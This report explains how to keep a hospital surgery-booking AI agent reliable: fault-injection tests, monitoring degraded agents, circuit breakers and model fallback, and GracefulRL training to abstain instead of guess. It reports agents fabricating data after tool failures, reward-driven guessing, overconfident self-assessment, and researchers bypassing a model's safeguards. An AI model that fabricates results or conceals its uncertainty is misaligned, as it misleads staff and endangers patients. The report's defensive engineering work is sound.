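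The wording of an error message can't help when no message appears. Kraishan told two models to check every tool result, but they noticed no more faults than before. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, telling models never to invent values reduced fabrication overall, but not when the data was incomplete. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* cut dishonest replies from 14.1% to 0.9% by adding a sentence that made the model write "OK" or "FAILED" before answering. However, the tools in that test never returned a usable value, so the result may not apply to a partial calendar that looks complete. It would be safer for the calendar to send the number of bookings along with the list, so that ordinary code can compare the two.

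### MeshHeal: noticing that an agent has become worse

An agent can get worse even when its tools work perfectly. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *MeshHeal*, using a network of six agents that passed reasoning and maths problems to one another. They secretly replaced the 120-billion-parameter model behind two of the agents with a one-billion-parameter model. Both agents kept answering promptly and in the right format, so a heartbeat check would have missed the fault, which engineers call a gray failure.

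MeshHeal protects the current task before it decides whether an agent's performance has declined. A neighbour with the same skills scores each piece of work three times on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system uses the median. If the median is 0.4 or lower, or the three scores differ widely, two reviewers discuss the work. If they also rate it at 0.4 or lower, they write replacements, which another review step combines into one.

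The scores also build up a record of each agent. MeshHeal calculates how far the agent falls short of healthy neighbours on the same type of work, and averages its last eight shortfalls. It then computes

*z* = (*x* − *m*) / max(*m* − *p*, 0.10),

where *x* is the agent's average shortfall, *m* is the median among healthy neighbours and *p* is their 25th percentile. The denominator allows for the ordinary variation between healthy agents. Suppose *m* is 0 and *p* is −0.04. An agent with an average shortfall of 0.15 has a *z* of 1.5, which is above the threshold of 1.2, so two reviewers check everything it produces. With a shortfall of 0.25, *z* is 2.5. Two consecutive results of 2 or more isolate the agent, and its work goes to the nearest agent with the right skill.

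An isolated agent would normally produce no new evidence of recovery, so MeshHeal makes it eligible for a trial task after every ten tasks and always has two reviewers check the result. If the agent's scores improve, it returns under close review, which is later removed.

MeshHeal's accuracy was 83.1% before the swap to weaker models and 83.9% after it. The best competing method reached 80.7% after the swap and processed more than twice as much text as MeshHeal. A system that routed every task through a single manager fell from 78.7% to 42.4%, because the manager was one of the agents with a weaker model. In a separate test in which the agents declined and recovered at different times, MeshHeal isolated them after averages of 8 and 12 tasks. Once each agent's original model was back, MeshHeal took about 45 tasks to return it to normal work.

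A hospital couldn't copy this arrangement directly. MeshHeal finds a weak agent by comparing it with healthy ones, but a hospital's booking agents would probably all use the same model. If the supplier changed that model for the worse, all the agents would decline together and the comparison would miss it. The hospital could instead run a fixed set of practice bookings every night and check the agents' answers against known correct ones.

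Chen and colleagues also found that models told they were unreliable at certain skills often solved problems that needed those skills anyway. To test what happens when a weaker model takes over, a hospital should therefore install a weaker model in the test copy rather than tell the usual one to perform badly.

### Testing a copy of the booking system

The copy needs fictitious patients, the hospital's real scheduling rules and no connection to the system that texts patients. An injector sits between the agent and the copied calendar and diaries. These three faults would cover a good deal of what could go wrong with a surgery booking:

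| Fault | How to inject it | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete calendar | The calendar returns half of Thursday's bookings and reports success. | No room or surgeon has two operations at once. The patient has a valid booking or is on a named clerk's list. |
| Permanent silent drop | The surgeon's diary stops answering just after the agent reserves a room. | Within ten minutes, the patient is on the clerk's list and the room is marked provisional. The patient has received no confirmation. |
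| Delayed reply | The calendar saves the booking, but its reply arrives after the agent has stopped waiting. | The patient has exactly one booking, even if the agent tries again. |

An agent that books nobody can pass the first two tests, and it should pass if it hands every patient over properly. The hospital should separately measure how much useful work the agent still does when calls fail, so that a high productivity score can't offset a double booking.

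Ordinary code should read the copy's database and its outgoing messages to decide whether a run passes. AI judges are less dependable for this. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, two AI judges agreed on the type of behaviour in only 67% of runs, but in 94% when they compared the final answer with a known correct one.

The hospital also needs several runs without faults, because an agent's results can vary even when every call works. Kraishan found that two fault-free runs of the same task left the records in the same state only 63% of the time. Some of that variation would be harmless in a booking system, where two free slots may suit a patient equally well, so the pass criteria should test whether the schedule follows the rules rather than require one particular schedule.

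One successful run with each fault also isn't enough to show that an agent handles it reliably. *Claw-Eval* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 failed at least one of three attempts on a quarter of general tasks. As with CareConnect's 150 safety scenarios, a perfect score would still leave doubt, because even 300 runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of about 1%.

The hospital should inject each fault deliberately at every step, as well as injecting faults at random to find unexpected problems. If each call has a 10% chance of failing, a booking with five calls has a 41% chance of at least one fault, and in many runs no fault will occur at the dangerous moment between reserving the room and reserving the surgeon. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) tested every method it compared on the same repeatable fault schedules.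 A hospital could do this before and after a model update, so that a change in the results is less likely to come from an easier set of faults.

The test should continue after the fault ends. Suppose the surgeon's diary starts working again an hour later, but the clerk has already phoned the patient and agreed on the following Tuesday. If the agent then finishes its old task and books Thursday as well, it has failed the test.

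## When the model itself is unavailable: switching to another model

An agent can fail even when all its tools work, because the model behind it usually belongs to another company. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards available to selected cybersecurity partners. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone the same day.

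The order cited national security but gave no specific concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic complied, but argued that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

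Customers had little notice. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time. The software developer Willison (2026) had read the announcement by 9:01 pm and ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. At 9:59 pm the script received an error that recommended Opus 4.8, another Claude model, which the order didn't cover.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, about 18 days after it became unavailable. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce". Anthropic had also added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and the restored service flagged harmless coding requests more often than before.

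A hospital that had moved its booking agent to Fable 5 at launch and dismantled its previous setup would have had about an hour on a Friday night to rebuild that setup. If it had kept the previous model's instructions and test results, switching back could have been routine.

Most interruptions are much shorter. On 23 July 2026, some users of OpenAI's models got errors over a period of 6 hours and 42 minutes. OpenAI (2026) attributed the errors to a supplier's maintenance system, which changed more network equipment than intended and removed routes that carried traffic. The service had begun to recover when the supplier's automatic defences against flooding attacks started dropping traffic, causing a second wave of errors.

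Two days later, OpenAI's engineers fixed another outage by removing a faulty configuration. About an hour and a half after that, an automatic process put it back and the service failed again (OpenAI, 2026). Because a restored service can fail again, a hospital has to plan the switch back to its usual model as carefully as the switch away from it.

### Timeouts and retries

Ordinary code has to manage the switch to another model, because a model that has stopped responding can't detect the outage. This code often sits in a gateway, a program that relays all the agent's calls to models.

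The gateway first needs a timeout, the longest it will wait for a reply. If the time runs out, it can retry after a delay that grows with each attempt, such as one second, then two, then four (exponential backoff). Engineers usually add jitter, a small random variation in the delay, so that thousands of customers don't all retry at the same instant.

Retries can make an outage worse because overload often triggers retries, which then add to the overload (Brooker, 2022, *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*). Retries also multiply when several layers of software each make them. If the agent's framework, the gateway and the provider's software each make up to four attempts, one request can become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls.

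The limit on retries should depend on what the hospital can do instead. In the earlier example, four in five faults are transient and each retry of a transient fault has a 50% chance of working, so the first retry succeeds 40% of the time. If all earlier retries have failed, the chance falls to 33% for the second, 25% for the third and 17% for the fourth. With a ten-second timeout, a failed third retry takes 14 seconds including the delay, and a failed fourth takes 18. A hospital with a tested second model that answers in five seconds might retry only once, while one whose only alternative is a busy clerk could reasonably retry three times.

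Retrying cannot fix some errors. Willison's script received a 404, the standard code for something that does not exist, so waiting that night would not have helped. Error codes can also be wrong. A 429 normally means that a customer has sent too many requests, but OpenAI (2026) reports that its systems wrongly returned it to users of Codex, its coding agent, on 2 June 2026. A gateway that responded only by slowing down would have delayed requests even though it had not reached its limit.

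### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops the gateway from waiting on a failed model again for every patient. The breaker is normally closed, which means it lets calls through. After too many failures it opens, and the gateway sends requests elsewhere without trying the failed model. After a pause it becomes half-open and lets a test call through. The breaker closes if that call succeeds and reopens if it fails.

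Customers don't usually see signs of a circuit breaker, but during the 25 July outage some OpenAI users saw error messages with a label ending in "circuit_open", according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT Down?*.

*AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives example circuit breaker settings for agents. The breaker opens if half the calls in a 60-second window fail or if five calls in a row time out, and then tests the service every 30 seconds. AWS tells designers to adjust these numbers for each service. For example, an agent that makes only two calls a minute would reach the 50% threshold after one error, so a small hospital should also require a minimum number of calls before the breaker can open.

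The gateway then needs a list of alternatives to try in order. AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* suggests a second tool, then a degraded mode, then a person. For a booking agent, this would mean a second model, then a program with fixed rules that shows the calendar and records each request, then a clerk who makes the booking.

### One outage, minute by minute

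Suppose the first model fails at ten o'clock and stays down for 78 minutes. Many Claude models had problems for that long, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). The gateway uses Amazon's thresholds, a ten-second timeout, and up to three retries after delays of one, two and four seconds. Timeouts count only towards the five-in-a-row rule. The second model also fails for a while.

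| Time | What happens | Where new requests go |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The first model stops answering just as the gateway sends a call about patient A. | First model |
| 10:00:47 | The third retry times out, which makes four timeouts in a row. A's request goes to the second model. | First model |
| 10:01:00 | A call about patient B, sent ten seconds earlier, also times out. This is the fifth timeout, so the breaker opens and B's request goes to the second model. | Second model |
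| 10:01:30 | A test call to the first model fails. The gateway keeps testing every 30 seconds. | Second model |
| 10:21:00 | Two of the second model's four calls in the past minute have returned errors, so its breaker opens too. | Fixed rules and the clerk |
| 10:45:00 | A test call to the second model succeeds. | Second model |
| 11:18:00 | A test call to the first model succeeds. | First model |

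Patient A waits 47 seconds before the second model receives the request, and Patient B waits ten. Later patients' requests go straight to a working model. Without the circuit breaker, each of those patients would also wait 47 seconds.

The weak point is that the gateway returns to the first model after one successful test, which a model that still fails half its calls will pass half the time. If the gateway required five successes in a row, such a model would pass only about 3% of the time. Requests that reached the clerk between 10:21 and 10:45 should stay with the clerk, or a patient could get two bookings.

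### Salesforce's spare copy of the same model

*When LLMs Go Down, Ensure Your Agents Stay Up* describes a working version of this at Salesforce, a business software company. Its Agentforce agents normally call OpenAI. If a request fails, the gateway sends it to the same model on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. If at least 40% of OpenAI traffic fails within 60 seconds, all requests go to Azure. The breaker resets after 20 minutes if OpenAI has recovered. This pause is much longer than Amazon's 30 seconds because Salesforce wants to avoid switching back and forth during a partial recovery.

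If a request takes too long, the gateway also sends a second one in parallel and uses whichever answer arrives first. This is fairly harmless when the model only writes text, but a booking agent would have to make sure that only one of the two answers could reserve a room.

Salesforce claims 99.99% availability, which would allow about 53 minutes of downtime a year. It publishes no measurements with the claim and doesn't say what period the figure covers. An agent that answers incorrectly also still counts as available.

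The hospital's instructions and tests should largely carry over to a spare copy of the same model. But a spare copy wouldn't have helped with Fable 5, because the order applied to the model wherever it ran. Anthropic had to restore access on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well.

### Two providers can fail together

A model from another company protects against both a withdrawal and a network failure at the first provider. How much it protects depends on whether the two providers fail independently. Suppose each is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both are down for

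0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025, or 0.0025% of the time,

which is about 13 minutes a year. Now suppose that a fifth of each provider's downtime comes from a cause that stops both. Joint downtime is then at least

0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001, or 0.1% of the time,

which is nearly nine hours a year and 40 times as much. Put another way, when the first provider fails, the chance that the second is also down is at least 20%, not 0.5%. Adding a third provider would barely help if the same causes stopped that one too.

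Nobody has published a reliable figure for the fraction of failures that providers share, but it probably isn't zero. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages, which Walker's *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) called unusual. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". No public evidence confirms a common cause, so the overlap may have been a coincidence.

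Simultaneous outages have the same immediate effect on customers whether they share a cause or coincide by chance. Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from several companies, also had problems, which it blamed on the outages at Grok and Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

Customers can also spread a failure from one provider to another by all switching at once. AWS's *Minimizing correlated failures in distributed systems* includes an engineer's story of losing his home internet during the pandemic and switching to his phone's connection. Many of his neighbours did the same, and the phone network slowed down. If a large AI provider fails and all its customers have the same backup, the backup provider could face a similar rush.

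The recent incidents show how the value of a spare depends on the failure:

| Incident in 2026 | Another model from the same company | The same model on another company's servers | A model from another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 suspension, June | Worked | Also suspended | Would have worked |
| OpenAI network failure, 23 July | Unreliable | Might have worked | Would probably have worked |
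| ChatGPT, Claude and Grok outages, 3 September | Unreliable | Might have worked | Depended on the company |
| Errors across many Claude models, 23 November | Unreliable | Might have worked | Would probably have worked |

Amazon's guidance gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed by Claude 3 Haiku as an example of a fallback chain. Both models are now old, but the more lasting problem is that the same company makes both.

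Switching to another model doesn't help if the calendar is down. On 13 November, Claude had two outages, and a Microsoft 365 failure the same day cut off its connection to Microsoft mail and calendars. Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day* reports that Anthropic did not link its own outages to Microsoft's. A hospital that kept its bookings in such a calendar would have needed its clerks and a printed list.

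### Amazon's case against fallback

Amazon's advice on agents recommends fallback chains, but AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, written by a senior Amazon engineer, explains why the company almost never uses fallback in its own services. A second model from another company is meant to be a spare, but it behaves differently enough that the article's objections to fallback apply to it.

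A fallback rarely runs, and engineers find it hard to recreate the conditions of a real outage in a test, so a mistake in the fallback can stay hidden for months or years. By the time the mistake appears, the people who wrote the code may have forgotten how it works. The fallback can also fail, and it may add load to a system that is already under strain.

A fallback made a failure at Amazon much worse in about 2001. Its shopping website had begun to show delivery times for every product, and the database couldn't keep up with the requests. Engineers therefore put a cache, a store of recent answers, on each web server. If a cache failed, its server queried the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at around the same time. Every server then queried the database at once and locked it up. The website went down, and so did Amazon's warehouses worldwide, which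 used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have lost the delivery times.

According to the article, the design was illogical because the database couldn't handle the full load, which was why Amazon had built the caches. A hospital could make the same mistake. A second model that reads the whole calendar for every request might work well in a small test, then slow the calendar for every ward when it takes over all the bookings.

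The article's preferred remedy is to make the main system more reliable, but a hospital can't do that with another company's model. It can still use another of the article's remedies, which is to send people the data before they need it. For example, a ward that already has tomorrow's operating list doesn't need a fallback to find out who is coming.

### Keeping the spare in use

Much of Amazon's objection no longer applies if the spare model is always doing real work. The article recommends running both paths continuously and treating them as equally valid, which it calls failover.

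A hospital could send 10% of its bookings to the second model every day. With 60 bookings a day in total, the second model would handle 120 over 20 working days. A fault that spoils one booking in 50 would then have a 91% chance of appearing at least once (1 − 0.98¹²⁰), while the first model is still available to take over. For staff to notice the fault, the validator and the daily count of patients would have to cover both models.

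The objection still partly stands, because a second model that handles six bookings a day may fail when it gets all 60, as Amazon's database did when every cache failed. The hospital should occasionally send it all bookings for a morning, with staff ready to switch back. Amazon's guidance for agents suggests quarterly exercises, which is probably too seldom by the article's own standard.

Fixed rules and clerks are harder to keep in constant use, and practice doesn't make them equivalent to the model. The article accepts that some fallbacks are necessary, such as staff writing flight times on whiteboards when an airport's displays fail, and advises using them as often as possible. AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring* adds that staff need rehearsed instructions that work without the agent's systems, and warns against storing those instructions in systems that would be down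 when staff need them.

### Testing the substitute

A backup model can answer every call and still be unsafe. Vinay notes that falling back to a weaker model lowers correctness without triggering alerts, and that users often notice the problem before monitoring detects it. A circuit breaker measures failed calls and delays, so it would not detect a model that responds promptly but books the wrong surgeon.

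Instructions written for one model may also work badly with another. The Johns Hopkins researchers refined their instructions on simulated days until ChatGPT 5.4 followed the rules, and nobody knows how another model would handle the same text. In SCHEDBench, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 produced very different shares of valid schedules from the same problems, although the same company released them only weeks apart.

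The hospital should therefore run all its tests on the substitute, including the injected tool faults, and repeat them when either model changes. It should also test the switch itself. If the first model fails halfway through a booking, the second should use the calendar rather than the first model's last message to work out what remains to be done.

A substitute model that passes fewer tests can be limited to fewer permissions. For example, it might hold slots provisionally until a clerk confirms them. Amazon's guidance recommends telling users when quality has dropped. In a hospital, clerks and schedulers need that warning most because they can check the affected bookings.

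Some substitutions happen without any outage. Since Fable 5's return, when the new classifier blocks a request, Anthropic has passed it to Opus 4.8 and notified the user. The classifier looks for cybersecurity misuse, so it should rarely affect appointments, but a hospital that uses Fable 5 should test Opus 4.8 too, because Opus 4.8 could end up handling some steps of a booking.

### What the fallback costs

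The effect of losing a model depends on how much the system relied on it. In *SIGMA*, the traffic-control system whose language model failed at random in simulations, that model has a fairly small role. It turns written instructions, such as a request to give an ambulance priority, into numerical priorities. A separately trained controller chooses the signals based on the queues, the waiting times and the previous signal. If the language model fails, the lights can keep responding to traffic, but operators can no longer change priorities through written instructions.

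The average loss from model failures, by the formula given earlier for *SIGMA*, is the chance of a failure times the difference in performance between the two modes. Suppose a hospital receives 40 booking requests each working day. Its agent books 90% of them the same day, while the fixed rules and clerks book 50%. If the model is down 0.5% of the time, the average loss is 0.005 × (90 − 50) = 0.2 same-day bookings per 100 requests, or about 20 in a year of 10,000 requests.

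But all 20 could fall within little more than one working day. A suspension like Fable 5's would last 12 weekdays and affect 480 requests, and 192 fewer patients would get a same-day booking. The clerks would have to work through that backlog while new requests kept arriving, so the hospital should measure how its fallback performs over two or three weeks as well as over an hour.

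## Training a model to fall back instead of guessing

The fallbacks described so far start when something outside the model detects a problem, such as a failed call or a broken rule. If a patient asks for Dr Lee and the hospital has two surgeons of that name, an agent that picks one at random may set off none of these alarms. It would be safer if the model itself stopped when it was likely to be wrong. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, present a way to train this behaviour, which they call GracefulRL. (They are a different team from the Arora and colleagues who wrote the discharge agent's delegation policy.)

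### Why training rewards guessing

Developers improve language models partly through reinforcement learning. The model tries a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. In mathematics and coding, a correct result usually scores 1 and anything else scores 0. Answering "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, so training favours guessing even when the guess is unlikely to be right.

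Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models that guess to students who bluff in exams that don't penalise wrong answers. Most of the benchmarks that developers compete on use the same scoring, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. They want to change how these benchmarks are scored because they doubt that adding a few tests for made-up answers would offset the incentive to guess on the others.

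### When to act and when to fall back

GracefulRL adds fallback as a third outcome, alongside success and error. Success earns 1, an error earns 0, and a fallback earns *c*, a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. Falling back could mean declining to answer, undoing changes or handing the task to somebody else.

If an attempt succeeds with probability *q*, its average reward is

*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 0 = *q*,

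while falling back earns *c* for certain. A model that maximises its reward should therefore attempt the task only if *q* is greater than *c*. With *c* = 0.8, it should book the operation if it has a 90% chance of getting it right and call a clerk if it has a 70% chance.

Choosing *c* means judging how bad an error is relative to how good a success is. A success scores 1 − *c* more than falling back and an error scores *c* less, so *c* = 0.8 treats an error as four times as bad as a success is good. A hospital that considers a wrong booking 99 times as bad as a correct one is good would need *c* = 0.99.

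### How ordinary training collapses

The obvious approach is to use this reward in a standard policy-gradient method, which makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Arora and colleagues used two common versions, GRPO and RLOO, to train a small neural network with 4 million parameters on a maze. The network could either find its way to a goal within 50 steps or take a short, clear passage to a safe square. Hitting a wall or running out of steps counted as an error.

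With *c* = 0.4, both methods soon produced a network that went to the safe square every time. RLOO also did this at every other tested value of *c* from 0.3 upwards. At 0.1, the network trained with RLOO stopped using the safe square. At 0.2, close to its initial success rate, it still succeeded sometimes but soon stopped improving.

Falling back was the better choice for a network that rarely reached the goal. But the network could have learned to solve more mazes, and it stopped practising. Ordinary training maximises P(success) + *c* × P(fallback), and its push towards success shrinks as successes become rare. Suppose a model falls back 98% of the time, succeeds 1% of the time and errs 1% of the time. In the simplest case, where the model has one adjustable score for each outcome, the push on the success score is

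P(success) × (1 − average reward) = 0.01 × (1 − 0.402) ≈ 0.006.

GracefulRL replaces the objective with

(1 − *c*) × log P(success) + *c* × log(1 − P(error)).

A logarithm falls steeply near zero, so the first term strongly penalises a model that almost never succeeds, and the second penalises one that almost always errs. In the same example, the push on the success score is about 0.59, roughly a hundred times as strong. With *c* = 0, only the first term remains, which is the objective used by MaxRL, an earlier method from *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

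### One update with eight attempts

Suppose a model tries a task eight times with *c* = 0.4, and gets two successes, three fallbacks and three errors. GracefulRL divides 0.6 equally among the successes, and 0.4 equally among the five attempts that were not errors. It then subtracts the average, which is 0.125. (Arora and colleagues often add a small smoothing constant to the denominators, which this example omits.)

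| Outcome | Attempts | Share for each attempt | GracefulRL's push | Ordinary push (reward minus average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 2 | 0.6/2 + 0.4/5 = 0.38 | +0.255 | +0.6 |
| Fallback | 3 | 0.4/5 = 0.08 | −0.045 | 0 |
| Error | 3 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.4 |

A positive number makes that kind of attempt more likely. Here the update makes falling back slightly less likely, because the model has sometimes succeeded.

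Suppose the two successes had been errors. No attempt receives the 0.6 share for successes, each fallback gets 0.4/3 ≈ 0.133, and the average is 0.05. Subtracting the average gives a push of +0.083 for each fallback and −0.05 for each error, so the model learns to fall back on this task. With MaxRL, the model would learn nothing from the same batch, because the update is zero when no attempt succeeds (*RL2ML*, 2026).

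If all eight attempts are fallbacks, however, they get the same share and GracefulRL's update is zero too. Arora and colleagues prove that the training signal survives near a collapse, but their proof concerns the exact average over all possible attempts, not a batch of eight. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the parent method, shows that training with a limited number of attempts optimises only an approximation of the objective. For a task that succeeds 1% of the time, the full objective makes the signal from success 100 times as strong as in ordinary training. By the paper's formula, the signal is about 7 times as strong with eight attempts and about 47 times with 64.

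This matters most when *c* is high. In the maze with *c* = 0.8, even GracefulRL ended up always falling back when it was trained with 16 or 32 attempts per update. With 64, it still succeeded in some attempts.

### What the objective does below the threshold

The rule "attempt only if *q* is greater than *c*" follows from the three-way reward, but GracefulRL trains on the logarithmic objective, under which a different rule is optimal. The calculation below is not in Arora and colleagues' paper.

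Suppose the model can't tell which of its attempts at a task will succeed, and it attempts the task with probability *a*. Then P(success) = *aq* and P(error) = *a*(1 − *q*), so the objective is

(1 − *c*) log(*aq*) + *c* log(1 − *a*(1 − *q*)).

Setting its derivative with respect to *a* to zero gives

(1 − *c*)/*a* = *c*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *a*(1 − *q*)), and therefore *a* = (1 − *c*)/(1 − *q*).

If *q* is at least *c*, this value is 1 or more, so the model should always attempt the task, much as the threshold rule recommends. If *q* is below *c*, the model should still attempt it some of the time, and its error rate is

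*a*(1 − *q*) = 1 − *c*,

however small *q* is, as long as it isn't zero.

If a hospital sets *c* = 0.95 and the agent would get 1,000 difficult bookings right half the time, the threshold rule sends all 1,000 to a clerk. The logarithmic objective is highest if the agent attempts 100 of them and gets 50 wrong. The hospital chose a high *c* because errors are serious, so it would probably consider 50 wrong bookings a failure of the training.

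Training on a limited number of attempts changes this result for the hardest tasks. With *N* attempts per task, the same reasoning implies that the model should always fall back if

*q* < *c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)(*N* − 1)).

For *c* = 0.8 and *N* = 32, that means any task with less than about an 11% chance of success. A task with a 50% chance would still have an error rate close to 20%. A developer who needs fewer errors could raise *c*, but the maze results suggest this takes more attempts per update. Setting *c* in training doesn't guarantee an error rate, so a hospital would have to measure the errors itself.

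### Mathematics: far fewer errors, but many wrong answers remain

Arora and colleagues next trained two Qwen3 language models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Each model learned five levels of caution at once, from *c* = 0 to *c* = 0.8. A sentence at the end of each problem specified the level. For the highest level, it was "Be quite careful and avoid guessing."

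The clearest result comes from AIME, a difficult American school competition. Raising *c* from 0 to 0.8 cut the larger model's rate of wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

That is a large improvement, but at least a third of the model's answers in the cautious setting were still wrong. An error rate of 79.1% leaves at most 20.9% for correct answers, so the cautious setting got at most 17.8% right and must have fallen back on at least 73% of attempts. A model that knew its chances and followed the threshold rule would have been right at least 80% of the time when it answered. The calculation above predicts a shortfall of this kind, although the model's poor judgement of its own chances could also explain it.

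The main competing method, RLCR, trains a model to state its confidence along with its answer, and the answer is used only if that confidence meets a separate threshold. GracefulRL had more successes and fewer errors than RLCR at both model sizes. The comparison is less convincing for the smaller model, because its RLCR version stated only three confidence levels (0, 0.1 and 0.2), which left few distinct thresholds to choose from.

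Another alternative kept the fallback reward below the model's current success rate to avoid the collapse seen in the maze, but it eventually led to the opposite problem. By the end of training, the larger model fell back on fewer than 0.1% of attempts and gave wrong answers on about 57%.

Arora and colleagues also tested whether the caution carried over to AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions, some of them medical. They measured abstention with an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's abstentions that were correct with the share of unanswerable questions it declined. The score rose from 0.472 at *c* = 0.2 to 0.677 at *c* = 0.8, compared with 0.590 for a general-purpose Qwen3 model of the same size. However, a model that declined every question would score about 0.62 on the pooled set, because 44.7% of the questions were unanswerable.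 The published scores are averages over datasets, so this comparison is approximate, but it suggests that 0.677 is modest evidence of good judgement.

### Minesweeper: when to stop taking risks

The Minesweeper experiment is closer to a booking agent's work, because the agent has to decide repeatedly whether to take another step. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model played on a six-by-six board with six hidden mines. Uncovering every safe square counted as a success, and hitting a mine or making an invalid move counted as an error. Reaching the turn limit with neither outcome counted as a fallback. Training games had a limit of eight turns, and the test used 500 new boards with a limit of 12.

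| Method | *c* | Success | Error | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxRL | 0 | 67.4% | 17.0% | 15.6% |
| GracefulRL | 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% | 20.6% |
| GracefulRL | 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% | 16.6% |
| GracefulRL | 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% | 20.8% |
| RLOO | 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At *c* = 0.5, the model won more games and hit fewer mines. Arora and colleagues suggest that caution led it to safer positions, which made the games easier to finish. The result appears to come from one training run per setting, so another run might give a smaller gain.

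MaxRL's errors were concentrated late in the game. If a model gets no reward for an unfinished board, guessing on its last turns can't lower its reward. A booking agent rewarded only for completed bookings could also start guessing as a patient's deadline approaches, when there is the least time to correct a wrong booking.

The fallback in this game was very easy, though, because the model could reach the turn limit safely by choosing squares that were already visible. RLOO's record of no errors is like that of a scheduler that books no appointments. In a hospital, running out of turns should count as a fallback only if the patient ends up on a clerk's list, and the training program would have to check that before awarding *c*.

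### What nobody has tested yet

Arora and colleagues did not test hospital tasks, coding agents or long sequences of actions, and their largest model had 4 billion parameters. The models in current booking agents are probably far larger, and most hospitals buy access to them and can't retrain them. The method learns from fresh attempts by the model being trained, and it is unknown whether it would work on stored records of past attempts, such as a hospital's old booking logs.

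No tool failed in any of the experiments either. The Minesweeper model always saw the true state of every uncovered square, but a booking agent may receive an incomplete calendar that looks complete, as in the earlier fault tests. Because the calendar looks complete, the agent's estimate of *q* would be high and it would go ahead with the booking, even if it had been trained to fall back when its estimate is low.

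Training in a simulated hospital could include such faults, since the simulator would know the true calendar and could score the booking as an error. The model might then learn to check the calendar against another record before booking. This could plausibly work for faults that leave some trace in what the agent can read, but training can't teach it to detect faults that leave none.

### Do current models know when they are wrong?

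The threshold is useful only if a model can roughly estimate how likely it is to succeed. In the discharge experiment, GPT-4o-mini assigned high confidence to every plan that failed. Research on newer models finds the same overconfidence, though some can partly tell easier tasks from harder ones.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open mathematical conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. The model then estimated its chance of resolving each conjecture and tried to do so. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three somewhat older models carry out 100 programming tasks, then asked a second copy of each model whether the finished work was correct.

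| Model | Task | Average predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 87 open conjectures | 62% | 10% | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 100 programming tasks | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | The same tasks | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The same tasks | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

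If ChatGPT had attempted only the conjectures it gave itself at least a 60% chance of solving, it would have tried 45 and solved seven. The 38 failures mostly wasted computing time, because the model didn't claim to have proved the problems it left open. An equally overconfident booking agent might leave 38 of 45 patients with wrong bookings.

Overconfidence is fairly easy to correct if the ranking is good. A hospital could record how often bookings with a stated confidence of 90% turn out to be right, and use that rate instead. When Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates this way, the average gap between predicted and actual success almost disappeared. But rescaling doesn't change the ranking, and with an AUROC of 0.58, no threshold would reliably separate that model's good work from its bad work.

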